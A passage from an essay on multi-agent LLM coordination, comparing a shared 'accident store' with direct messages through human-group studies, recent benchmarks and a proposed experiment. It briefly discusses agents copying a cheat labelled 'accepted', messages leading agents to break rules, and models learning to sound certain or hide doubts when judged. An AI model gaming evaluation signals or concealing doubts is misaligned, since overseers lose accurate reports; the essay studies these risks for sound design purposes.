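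Polymath8 also shows what open discussion can miss. The group had reduced the gap to 4,680 when James Maynard, working separately, reached 600 with a simpler method. He had read some of the group's posts but meant to avoid anything too close to the project, and he found the method by returning to an idea from several months earlier. Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions independently. Maynard then joined the project, which reduced the figure to 246. The shared record helped people connect and improve what they already knew, but the largest advance during the project came from Maynard pursuing his own approach. This is another reason to let some workers in a large group pursue a problem alone for a while.

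### Quick questions and recorded conversation

People can also settle small questions in writing if others read often enough. Polymath8 had as many as 50 comments a day at its peak, and readers pointed out typos and other small mistakes in Tao's posts almost immediately. The discussion was separate from the tidier material on the project's wiki. At one stage of Polymath1, by Nielsen's count, the blogs had more than 1,000 mathematical comments, while the wiki had about 59 pages and 11 registered contributors.

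Wikipedia makes the same division between the work and the conversation about it. Every article has a talk page where editors can ask questions, propose changes and argue about sources, and anyone can read the discussion later. Editors still needed to converse even though everyone could edit the article and its history recorded every change.

In *He Says, She Says* (2007), Kittur, Suh and colleagues found that the share of Wikipedia edits made to articles themselves fell from more than 90% in 2001 to about 70% in 2006, while a growing share went to discussion, rules and other work around the articles. An edit can be one comma or a whole page, so these figures don't measure hours of work. Some of the extra discussion may also have improved the articles.

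In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds in Wikipedia* (2008), Kittur and Robert Kraut compared changes in articles' quality ratings with the number of editors and two ways of coordinating. Editors could plan on the talk page, or a small group could give the article its structure by doing most of the writing. Adding editors improved quality only with suitable coordination and lowered it otherwise. When many people contributed, having a small group do most of the work helped, but more discussion didn't help in the same way. Both methods were more useful while an article was still taking shape.

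This was an observational study, so the articles with a small core of editors may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits a problem the accident store already has, since questions that everyone reads add to the reading as fast as entries do. The store should therefore attach each question to an entry and notify the entry's author, but let anyone who opens the entry see the exchange. Most of the open discussion should come in the first two rounds, when people are still deciding how to organize the timeline.

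### When the record lacks its context

People in offices often rely on asking a colleague even when they have plenty of written information. Mark Ackerman and Christine Halverson spent 18 months studying a telephone hotline that answered employees' questions about benefits and personnel policies at a large company. Their paper, *Considering an Organization's Memory*, follows one call in detail.

An employee, Michelle, calls because the company that provides her eye-care benefit has no record of her coverage. Joan, who takes the call, finds Michelle in the employee phone list, opens a record of the call and copies Michelle's social security number onto scrap paper. She takes the paper to another terminal and checks the payroll-based benefits database, which shows that Michelle is covered. The two companies' records disagree, and Joan has no set procedure for this.

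Joan asks Nichole, a more experienced colleague, who advises her to call the provider, find out what it needs and then refer the case to the benefits department. Back on the phone with Michelle, Joan vaguely remembers a similar case in which the provider accepted the hotline's word. She calls the provider and persuades it to do the same, so she doesn't have to refer the case.

Joan didn't search the company's documents. Hotline staff have to start answering within 45 to 60 seconds, and a search for the provider's name might return dozens of documents. Ackerman and Halverson argue that there was already too much detail for her to use, so adding more wouldn't have helped. Nichole could give a short answer that fitted the situation because she knew Joan's job and the tense relationship between the two departments.

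Even a correct record leaves out much of what its author knew. Joan could see that Michelle had coverage, but not how payroll had created the entry or whether there were special circumstances. Some of this has to be left out, because people in other departments couldn't use a record that included everything. The reader has to work out how the information applies to the new situation, which Ackerman and Halverson call recontextualization. This is hardest when the reader doesn't know what the author left out.

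The paper analyzes only one call, so it can't establish how often this happens. The call also shows a weakness of informal memory. Joan only half remembered the earlier case, and there is no sign that her solution became a procedure others could use. A colleague with the same problem might have to work out the solution again.

The entry "The control-room log's clock ran an hour fast" may leave out something worker 7 needs, such as whether the fault lasted all day. It should therefore quote the relevant sentence from the maintenance note and state the period it covers, but it doesn't need to include everything worker 3 read. Worker 7 can ask worker 3 about the rest if worker 3 is still available. If worker 3 is a language-model agent, the store can save its full context at the end of the session and reload it to answer the question. This is an advantage over Joan's hazy memory, though the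 agent may still misremember or misread that context.

### Trust without meeting

Polymath participants often worked with people they had never met. They could check each other's arguments, and some spent much of their time doing so. The mathematician Gergely Harcos checked the posts line by line and described himself as an early referee. Tao wrote simple programs to verify other people's numerical results.

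Reputation also helped. Cranshaw suggested that the chance to work with Gowers and Tao drew people to Polymath1. Tao was skeptical when he first heard a rumor about the result behind Polymath8, and there was nothing public to check yet. He took it seriously after a trusted friend told him privately that a leading journal had apparently accepted the paper and gave him some details of the argument.

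The accident store can provide the first kind of trust by linking each entry to its page and to any checks by others. It can also show how many of a worker's earlier entries passed checks, as a crude measure of reputation. This score will be unreliable when each worker has had only a few entries checked. If one of worker 3's two checked entries was wrong, worker 7 should look at page 24 instead of relying on the score.

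### Speaking freely on the record

Candor is the benefit of informal talk most likely to suffer from recording. If workers leave their doubts out of entries that the parent will read, even a store designed to capture everything may miss some of what they think.

Several Polymath participants describe this tension. Pace Nielsen, then an untenured assistant professor, was surprised when colleagues praised his bravery in taking part. Mistakes that would have stayed private in an ordinary collaboration were visible to many readers. Harcos posted several "proofs" of a claim that turned out to be false, but he didn't regret it because he thought it showed honestly how mathematicians work. Maynard posted ideas before he had thought them through because he believed this was more useful than waiting a few days. He also admits that he was probably more willing to post because he hadn't realized how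 many people were reading.

These people all chose to take part, and most found the atmosphere friendly. Their recollections are much weaker evidence about those who stayed away. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate who followed the project, suspected that many other students had also kept quiet because they had nothing to contribute. Their silence could reflect a lack of expertise more than fear. A stronger test would have to vary how closely others can observe similar people doing the same work.

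#### Curtains in a factory

*The Transparency Paradox* (2012) describes such a test, which Ethan Bernstein, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran at a mobile phone factory in China. The factory's open floor let managers watch the production lines. Bernstein first placed students on the lines as ordinary workers. The students found that their colleagues had developed faster or easier ways of working but hid them when managers came near. The workers switched back to the less efficient official procedure to avoid having to explain themselves.

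Bernstein had curtains put around four of the factory's 32 lines, chosen at random, and tracked production for several months. Output on the curtained lines rose by roughly 10 to 15%. Workers inside the curtains could still see each other, and the company could still count the phones they produced. The workers could try out changes and help each other without performing for passing managers.

The curtains also reduced distractions, and workers may have taken them as a sign of trust. People sometimes work harder just because researchers are paying attention to them, although the gain lasted longer than one would expect from novelty alone. Only four lines in one factory had curtains, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

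Hiding the process was also relatively safe because the company could test the finished phones. An investigation has no equivalent test for its conclusions. If worker 3 takes a shortcut when checking the gate records, the result may look exactly like that of a proper check. Bernstein's experiment supports giving a group some private space to try things out, but it offers much less support for hiding the evidence behind a finding.

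#### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied a committee whose members learned that others would eventually read what they said. The committee sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Staff had taped its meetings to help prepare the minutes, and most members believed that no full record survived. In 1993, they learned that transcripts existed. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after about five years.

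Researchers could therefore read what members had said both before and after they knew about publication. Hansen and colleagues used a program that groups words into topics when they tend to occur together. They compared changes among less experienced members with those among more experienced ones. Newer members have less established reputations, so they should have more to gain from looking competent and more to lose from looking foolish.

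Hansen and colleagues found that after 1993, less experienced members covered more topics and referred more to data when discussing the state of the economy, which suggests that they prepared better. When discussing what the committee should do, they took less part in the back-and-forth and stayed closer to the chairman's topics. Their influence, measured by whether later speakers took up their topics, rose, and the researchers concluded that better preparation probably outweighed the added conformity.

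Their method can't measure the whole loss of candor because it captures only the difference between experienced and inexperienced members. If publication made experienced members ask two fewer questions per meeting and inexperienced members three fewer, the measured effect would be one question, although everyone became quieter. The influence measure tracks whose topics others adopted and doesn't assess whether the committee made better decisions. The earlier *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals after the change. Together, the studies suggest that recording a discussion can improve what people bring to it but make them less willing to argue.

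Sealing private notes in the accident store and letting reviewers open them later may not restore candor. Federal Reserve members changed their behavior even though publication was five years away. A seal that ends after four rounds would probably reassure people less than that delay, particularly if the parent decides whom to hire for the next investigation.

### Which findings apply to AI workers

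Some of these results come from limits on how much anyone can read or know, and language-model workers have such limits too, even if they read much faster than people. Other results depend on embarrassment, ambition or fear of a manager, and a designer needs separate evidence before assuming that those results apply to language models.

| Finding from human groups | What it mainly depends on | Does it carry over without further evidence? |
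|---|---|---|
| Readers notice connections that nobody predicted | Different workers know different things | Yes, when workers have read different material |
| Latecomers struggle with a long discussion | Limited attention | Yes |
| A short record is hard to apply to a new case | Missing context | Yes |
| More discussion stops helping when many people contribute | Mostly limited attention, but also disputes between editors | The reading cost does, the disputes may not |
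| People pick up useful tasks without being asked | Interest, enjoyment and reputation | No |
| Factory workers hide better methods from managers | Fear of criticism or interference | No |
| Committee members prepare more and debate less | Reputation and careers | No |

The benefit in the first row may be smaller when the workers are copies of one language model. Sutherland spotted a subproblem because his training differed from that of the other participants. Ten copies of one model have the same training, so they may all overlook the same connection. They can still benefit when only one of them has read the document containing the missing fact, as in the clock example.

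Recording may affect language models even though they have no careers. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people or other programs judge to be good, so a model could learn to sound more certain when there are signs that its answer will be judged, without feeling anything like embarrassment. In Vaid's experiments, an "accepted" label made agents much more likely to copy a cheat, which shows that signs of approval can strongly affect them. Neither these experiments nor the factory and Federal Reserve results show whether agents hide doubts from a parent.

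The store can make admitting doubt routine. Each entry could require workers to fill in a line for "what I am least sure of". Worker 3 could write "I'm not certain that the note refers to the control-room clock", and the scheduler could then send somebody to check page 24. This works only if workers aren't penalized for answering honestly. If the parent uses the line to rank workers, human workers will soon learn to fill it with something harmless, and a model trained on those rankings might do the same.

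Human workers should also have somewhere to talk that the store doesn't record. They could test a half-formed theory there, provided that anything the investigation relies on goes into an entry with its evidence before others build on it. A reviewer could then check the evidence without seeing every abandoned idea or private disagreement. Nobody has yet shown that language-model workers become similarly more candid when their conversations go unrecorded, and a missing log would make mistakes harder to trace. Their rough notes can be kept out of what other workers read and still be available to a reviewer.

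## Testing a shared store against direct messages

The accident store now has subscriptions, version checks, a tidier and a reviewer. Before setting all this up, a designer would want to know whether the ten workers could do just as well by messaging each other. Most published experiments don't answer this, because they compare a complete system that has a store with others that don't, and those systems also differ in their prompts, their division of labor and how much computing they use.

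### What a fair test holds equal

Both teams need the same model, documents and instructions, apart from the instructions about the channel. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. Every agent receives the task and a time limit, and team members also get a note about a shared forum. The system sends them nothing while they work, so they decide when to read and post.

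More computation tends to improve answers whichever channel the workers use, so the teams also need equal numbers of tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that required combining several facts, with the same number of thinking tokens for each. With 500 tokens, the single agent was right 39.0% of the time on average, against 38.0% for a debate and 37.6% for a chain of workers. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

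They explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that team members write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can leave out something the reader needed, but it can't reveal more about the answer than the material it came from. The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of C, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when it doesn't, for example because the input is long or cluttered. A test on the accident report should therefore include one worker with all 100 pages. A store might beat messages and still do worse than leaving the work undivided.

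Tran and Kiela counted only the tokens that agents used for thinking. In a test of stores, that would understate the store's token use, because several workers may read the same entry, so the test has to count reading as well. Message size also matters. In *TeamGym* (2026), raising the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens lifted GPT-5.5's success rate on legal documents from 55.3% to 78.6%, with no further gain at 256. A store with 500-token entries would therefore have an unfair advantage over 32-token messages.

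The teams should also stop under the same rule. If one stops when its members agree and the other always works for four rounds, the second has more chances both to catch a mistake and to abandon a right answer.

A message also gives its recipient another chance to think. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) separates this effect from that of the message's content by letting some agents revise their answers without receiving anything. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), which studies whether messages lead agents to break rules, adds a placebo, a neutral message in the same format as the real one. On tasks that an agent could have completed properly without help, real messages raised violations by 20.3 percentage points compared with no message, but by 16.4 compared with the placebo. About 4 points therefore came from receiving a message, regardless of its content.

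Besides accuracy, a designer needs to measure the tokens, money and time used, and the number of missed dependencies, which are cases where one worker had a fact that another needed and the final answer doesn't reflect it. A designer also needs to measure how long a reviewer takes to find a planted error. None of the comparisons below reports that time, although easier review is one of the main reasons for having a shared store.

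### LbMAS and the credit due to the board

MetaGPT's agents already shared a pool of messages in 2023, which Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, describe as an aid to storing knowledge. In their own system, LbMAS, the blackboard is the only channel, and it also replaces each agent's private memory. LbMAS answers a question in these steps:

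1. A language model invents several experts suited to the question. They join five permanent agents: a planner, a critic, a conflict-resolver, a cleaner and a decider.
2. A control unit, which is also a language model, reads the question and the board and picks the agents that should act next.
3. Each chosen agent reads the whole board and writes its contribution there.
4. When chosen, the critic points out errors, and the cleaner deletes useless or repeated messages. The conflict-resolver names agents that contradict each other, and they discuss the matter in a private space before each posts a new message.
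5. The control unit picks again. The work ends when the decider gives an answer or after four rounds. If there is still no answer, every agent proposes one, and the system takes the proposal most similar to the others.

Han and Zhang tested LbMAS on six sets of questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. It averaged 81.68%. ChatEval, in which agents debate, was the best rival team with a fixed structure and averaged 80.56%. The model Qwen, reasoning alone, averaged 80.09%. But on MATH, a set of 500 mathematics problems, LbMAS scored 72.8%, lower than the 76.4% Qwen scored alone.

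The MATH result says more about the models than about the board. Each LbMAS agent ran on either Qwen or Llama, chosen at random, and Llama was weaker at mathematics. When every agent used the same model, the results were:

| Model | Questions | Model reasoning alone | LbMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | MATH | 76.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.5% | 96.1% |
| Llama | MATH | 62.2% | 58.4% |
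| Llama | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.8% | 92.6% |

So the team helped the stronger model slightly and hurt the weaker one. On MATH, it answered 11 more questions correctly with Qwen and 19 fewer with Llama. LbMAS also used several agents and rounds but was compared with a single attempt, so even the gain may come from the extra computation.

The comparison with ChatEval is fairer because both systems used the same two models. LbMAS used 13% fewer tokens on MATH. But the systems also differed in their agents' roles, how they chose which agent acted, and when they stopped. The stopping rule alone could explain LbMAS's lead on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where it scored 85.35% and ChatEval scored 84.21%. A version of LbMAS that always ended with a vote scored 85.17% with a limit of four rounds, but 84.21%, the same as ChatEval, with a limit of six or eight.

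Han and Zhang also removed parts of the system to see what they contributed. Without the control unit, which chose who acted, agents decided for themselves whether to respond. Accuracy hardly changed, but the system used 2.9 to 4.5 times as many tokens. When the cleaner marked messages instead of deleting them, scores fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Neither experiment removed the board. Until someone compares a shared pool with separate memories, as Han and Zhang recommend, none of the gain in accuracy can be credited to the board.

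These questions also can't reveal missed dependencies. Every LbMAS agent receives the full question, so no agent starts with a fact that another lacks.

*ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) raises the same problem with a much larger lead. The system writes programs for coding contests, using a blackboard with four parts: a precise restatement of the contest problem, possible strategies, tests that earlier drafts have failed, and repairs. A planner treats drafts as branches of a tree. It picks a promising draft, tests it, writes any failure on the board, and then asks agents for a new strategy, new code, more tests or a repair. The system can therefore use an input that breaks one draft to check the others.

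Across four models and four benchmarks, ARIADNE solved 29.7% of problems on its first submission, against 17.7% for the best rival, CodeSim. None of the study's four research questions tests ARIADNE without its board, but one keeps the board and changes the planner. With GPT-4o, ARIADNE solved 34.0% of problems on average using its full tree search, and 26.4% using a planner that always took the step that looked best at the time. CodeSim solved 17.6% with the same model. The tree search therefore accounts for nearly half of ARIADNE's lead over CodeSim, and the rest could come from the board, the agents or the tests they wrote.

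### Asking for volunteers

Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, came closer to changing one thing at a time. Their agents must answer a question by finding the right files in a large, disorganized collection and writing a program to analyze them. A language model first groups the files by name. A helper for each group opens some of its files in advance and notes how to use them. Another helper can search the web.

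The central agent can take up to ten actions. When it needs data, it posts a request on the blackboard without naming a helper. Every helper reads the request and decides whether it can help. In one example, three of the eight helpers replied, and together they had all the files needed to answer the question. In the direct-message version, the same central agent assigns tasks to specific helpers by name.

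| Model | Central agent assigns work | Helpers volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6% | 31.4% |

These are average scores over three benchmarks. Volunteering scored 2 to 4.5 points higher than assignment with every model and was about as fast. In one case where assignment failed, the question needed patients' ages from one spreadsheet and a particular protein score from another. The central agent used a similar-looking score from the wrong spreadsheet and got 74, when the correct answer was 60.

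Volunteering didn't always help. With Claude, assigning work gave better results on legal and environmental questions. Volunteering also cost 1.8 times as much per question, because every helper has to consider every request. Salemi and colleagues didn't test a central agent that spent the same amount on consulting more helpers, so some of the gain from volunteering may come from the extra spending.

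The experiment is good evidence for posting a question where all the helpers can see it when the asker doesn't know who has the answer. But it doesn't test workers sharing what they find, because the helpers write their replies on a separate board that only the central agent can read. Salemi and colleagues chose this design to stop helpers from influencing each other. In the accident investigation, the parent could post "Does anyone have information about the control-room clock?" and worker 3 would reply. But the parent would first have to suspect the clock, and worker 7 would learn of the reply only if the parent passed it on.

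### Studies that change the channel

The most direct comparison favors messages. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, among 2 to 100 agents. The agents could either send messages to chosen recipients, broadcast to everyone, or read and write shared files. Whatever they sent or wrote in one round became visible in the next.

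| Model | Direct messages | Broadcast | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9% | 40.4% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

Direct messages beat shared files with all three models, but the token counts weren't equal. With GPT-OSS, agents that sent direct messages scored 4.3 points higher but wrote 2.7 times as many tokens per round as those using files. The DeepSeek result is stronger evidence, since direct messages gained 7.4 points with only 18% more tokens written. These counts leave out the tokens agents read, which account for most of the tokens used with either a store or a broadcast.

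The tasks also suit direct messages. An agent that has to help sort a list knows from the start who the other agents are and what they need. The agents often failed for reasons that had little to do with finding information. In 37% of the runs that the researchers classified, some agents submitted too early, including one that had heard from only 28 of 100 agents. In 29%, agents received all the data and still calculated wrongly. A single agent with all the data did better than the team at every size that Liu and colleagues report for GPT-OSS. On the hardest tasks with 50 agents' worth of data, the single agent succeeded 26.7% of the time, and the team never did.

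Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, found the opposite for long coding tasks. In their system, DeLM, agents claim tasks from a shared list and post short findings to a common log, with files attached. With GPT-6-Astra, two agents using the full system worked 1.54 times as fast as one agent, and with Claude Opus 5.5 they worked 2.02 times as fast. When the researchers removed the log and had the agents message each other, these figures fell to 1.09 and 1.03. Accuracy with GPT-6-Astra also fell by 3 points, but that is about two of the 60 solutions the agents submitted, so it could easily be chance.

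Agents that kept the log but couldn't see who was working on what were slower than a single agent, so the log alone didn't produce the speed. In one run with the full system, two agents began adjusting the same five measurements of an optical device. One saw the other's claim, stopped its own search and went back to a different part of the design. People in offices get this awareness of others' work by looking around.

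Terminal-Bench scores were 3 to 4 points lower with four agents than with two. Mao and colleagues attributed this to agents sharing parts and building less of each solution themselves, so that a fault in one shared part could spoil several submissions.

#### Separating notes from sharing

A shared store lets each worker keep its own notes and read everyone else's, and most experiments credit both benefits to sharing. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a system called ScaleMAS, in which agents post entries that cite earlier ones and search the store for a limited number of results. To separate the two benefits, they ran four agents under three conditions: no store, a store in which each agent could find only its own entries, and a fully shared store.

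| Task | No store | Own entries only | Everyone's entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 38.0% | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Mathematical proofs | 36.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |
| Software repairs | 68.0% | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| Finding contradictions | 8.1% | 6.6% | 10.0% |

On the research questions, the store added 17.1 points, and about half of that came from agents' access to their own notes. Any comparison between a store and messages should therefore let the agents that send messages keep searchable notes.

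The last task resembles the accident report. The researchers took the documentation of 16 software projects and planted 20 contradictions in each, half of them between different files. An agent that reads one passage can't tell from it that another file disagrees. With a small model, the share of contradictions found rose from 29% with 16 agents to 51% with 128. Two other designs, DeLM and a debate in which all agents read each other's work, never found more than 7%. With Claude 5 Sonnet and a larger set of documents, eight ScaleMAS agents found 57.5%, compared with 10.6% for one. The scoring didn't penalize false alarms, though, so agents could report doubtful contradictions without lowering their scores.

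DeLM's poor result here conflicts with Mao and colleagues' findings. The two studies used entirely different models and mostly different tasks, and each team's own system won the comparison it ran. Qi and colleagues blame the amount that DeLM's agents have to read. In the version Mao and colleagues describe, agents see only what is new since they last looked and open older entries on request, which should reduce the amount they read. Shared stores evidently differ too much in design for one result to settle whether they work better than direct messages.

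The ranking of search results can matter as much as having a store. ScaleMAS ranks an entry higher when other agents cite it. Without this boost, the score of eight agents on the research questions fell from 60.0% to 40.8%. Citations would help less with the faulty clock, because no worker would cite worker 3's entry until it had seen why the entry mattered.

#### Sending messages to the right reader

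Messages can be improved as well. In *Proxifield* (Tambwekar, Feng and colleagues, 2026), agents stated in every round what they planned to do and what they needed to know. A program chose the recipients of messages by comparing these statements with what the other agents knew. It also connected some agents simply because they had different information.

Tambwekar and colleagues compared a shared board with routed messages on HiddenBench, where the facts that all agents share point to a wrong answer. Each agent also has one private fact, and together the private facts point to the right answer. With the smallest model, agents that posted to a shared board were right 77% of the time, and agents that used routed messages were right 63% of the time. With the largest model, the figures were 78% for the board and 79 to 81% for messages. The researchers suggest that only the most capable model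 could describe what it needed well enough for the routing program to find the right partner, and that posting a fact on a board takes less judgment.

In a simulated search for shipwreck survivors, drones using a shared board did worse than drones sending direct messages at every team size. In larger teams, they also did worse than drones that did not communicate. Every drone using the board read every update, though most updates probably concerned places far away.

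These studies suggest that messages work well when the sender can tell who needs a fact, and that a shared store is more useful when only the recipient can tell. They also suggest that a store everyone reads in full is a poor choice for a large group. Both conclusions are guesses, because the studies used different models and tasks, and several didn't equalize tokens.

### A test on the accident report

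A designer can test these guesses directly. The test needs about 40 accident reports of 100 pages, which can be altered copies of a smaller number of real ones. Ten language-model workers investigate each report under four conditions, and a single worker does so under the fifth:

| Condition | How a fact gets from one worker to another |
|---|---|
| No contact | It doesn't. The parent combines the ten final reports |
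| Through the parent | The parent reads every report and writes new instructions each round |
| Direct messages | The sender chooses one or more recipients |
| Shared store | The worker posts an entry, and others find it by subscription, search or chance |
| One worker | There is no need, because one worker reads all 100 pages |

All five setups use the same model. Each of the ten workers gets 50,000 tokens to cover all its reading, thinking and writing during the investigation. At 500 words a page, ten pages are about 6,700 tokens. Rereading them in each of four rounds takes 26,800 tokens, reading up to 3,000 tokens from other workers in each of the last three rounds takes up to 9,000, and writing takes 2,000. That leaves about 12,000 for reasoning. The parent, scheduler and tidier use another 50,000, so the single worker gets 550,000 to match the group's total.

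Every worker on a team can search its own notes and gets a list showing who has which documents, since message-senders would be at an unfair disadvantage without it. Messages and entries in the shared store have the same length limit, must cite their pages, and arrive at the start of the next round. A message to all nine siblings uses up some of each sibling's reading allowance. All teams work for four rounds, and the parent then writes the final account. The designer should spend equal effort on improving the instructions for each condition, using practice reports that are excluded from the results.

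#### What to plant

Each report contains three planted dependencies:

- In the first, the fact names the document it affects, such as "the control-room log's clock ran an hour fast". The sender can look up who has that log.
- In the second, only the recipient can see the connection. Worker 3 reads that the power to the east wall was off from 13:00 to 13:30, and worker 5 has a diagram that puts a gas sensor on that wall.
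- In the third, the two documents use different names for the same thing, such as "panel clock" and "control-room clock".

Before using a dependency, the designer checks that a worker with both passages gets the right answer and a worker with only one doesn't. Each report also includes a decoy that should change nothing, such as a note about a faulty clock in the pump room. The decoys expose teams that score well by correcting everything.

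Every condition runs twice on each report, once unchanged and once with a planted error. In a team's second run, the designer adds a false sentence, such as "the control-room clock ran an hour slow", to whatever worker 3 writes in the first round. If worker 3 writes to nobody, the error doesn't spread, which should count as an advantage of messages. For the single worker, the designer adds the sentence to its notes. That makes 400 runs and at most 220 million tokens.

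#### What to measure

The main measure is how many of the 120 dependencies the final accounts get right in the runs without a planted error. Suppose the accounts get 90 (75%) right with the store and 72 (60%) with messages. The standard error of that difference is about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points is unlikely to be chance. Dependencies in the same report may succeed or fail together, so 40 reports with three each are better than ten with twelve. With 40 dependencies of each kind, a comparison within one kind can reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

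For each missed dependency, the records should show whether the fact was never written down, never reached the worker who needed it, or reached that worker and had no effect. A better channel can fix only the second problem. The designer also measures tokens used, money spent, elapsed time, the number of false corrections prompted by the decoys, and the number of workers who built on the planted error.

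Reviewers then examine the runs in which workers communicated through the parent, by message or through the store. They see one run of each report from each condition. Half of these runs contain the planted error, and the reviewers don't know which. For each run, a reviewer gets the final account, the accident report and a complete log, and has 30 minutes to find where any error began. The 120 reviews take at most 60 hours. No reviewer should see the same report twice. The log has to include every message, with its sender, recipients and time. Otherwise errors would be easier to trace with the store only because nobody had recorded the messages.

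#### Which results would favor which design

The designer should write down the deciding results before running anything:

| Result | Design it favors |
|---|---|
| One worker finds as many dependencies as the best team | Leave the work undivided, unless time is short |
| The no-contact team finds about as many as the others | Isolated workers |
| The parent passes on nearly everything and adds little delay | Reports through the parent |
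| Messages match the store on all three kinds, and errors reach fewer workers | Direct messages |
| The store does better on the second and third kinds, and reviewers find errors at least as quickly | A shared store |
| The store finds more, but its planted errors often reach the final account | A shared store with checks before important entries are posted |

The results are likely to be mixed, in which case the choice depends on how often errors occur in ordinary work. Suppose that the store gets 18 more dependencies right over the 40 reports, but the planted error spoils the final account in 16 of its runs and only 8 of those with messages. Per report, the store gets 0.45 more dependencies right and adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a spoiled account. But the designer planted an error in every run. If a comparable error occurs in one real investigation in ten, the added risk falls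 to 2 percentage points. The store would then be the better choice unless a spoiled account does more than about 20 times as much harm as a missed dependency.

The designer should repeat the test on at least a few reports when changing models. In the HiddenBench results, switching to a larger model was enough to erase the board's lead.
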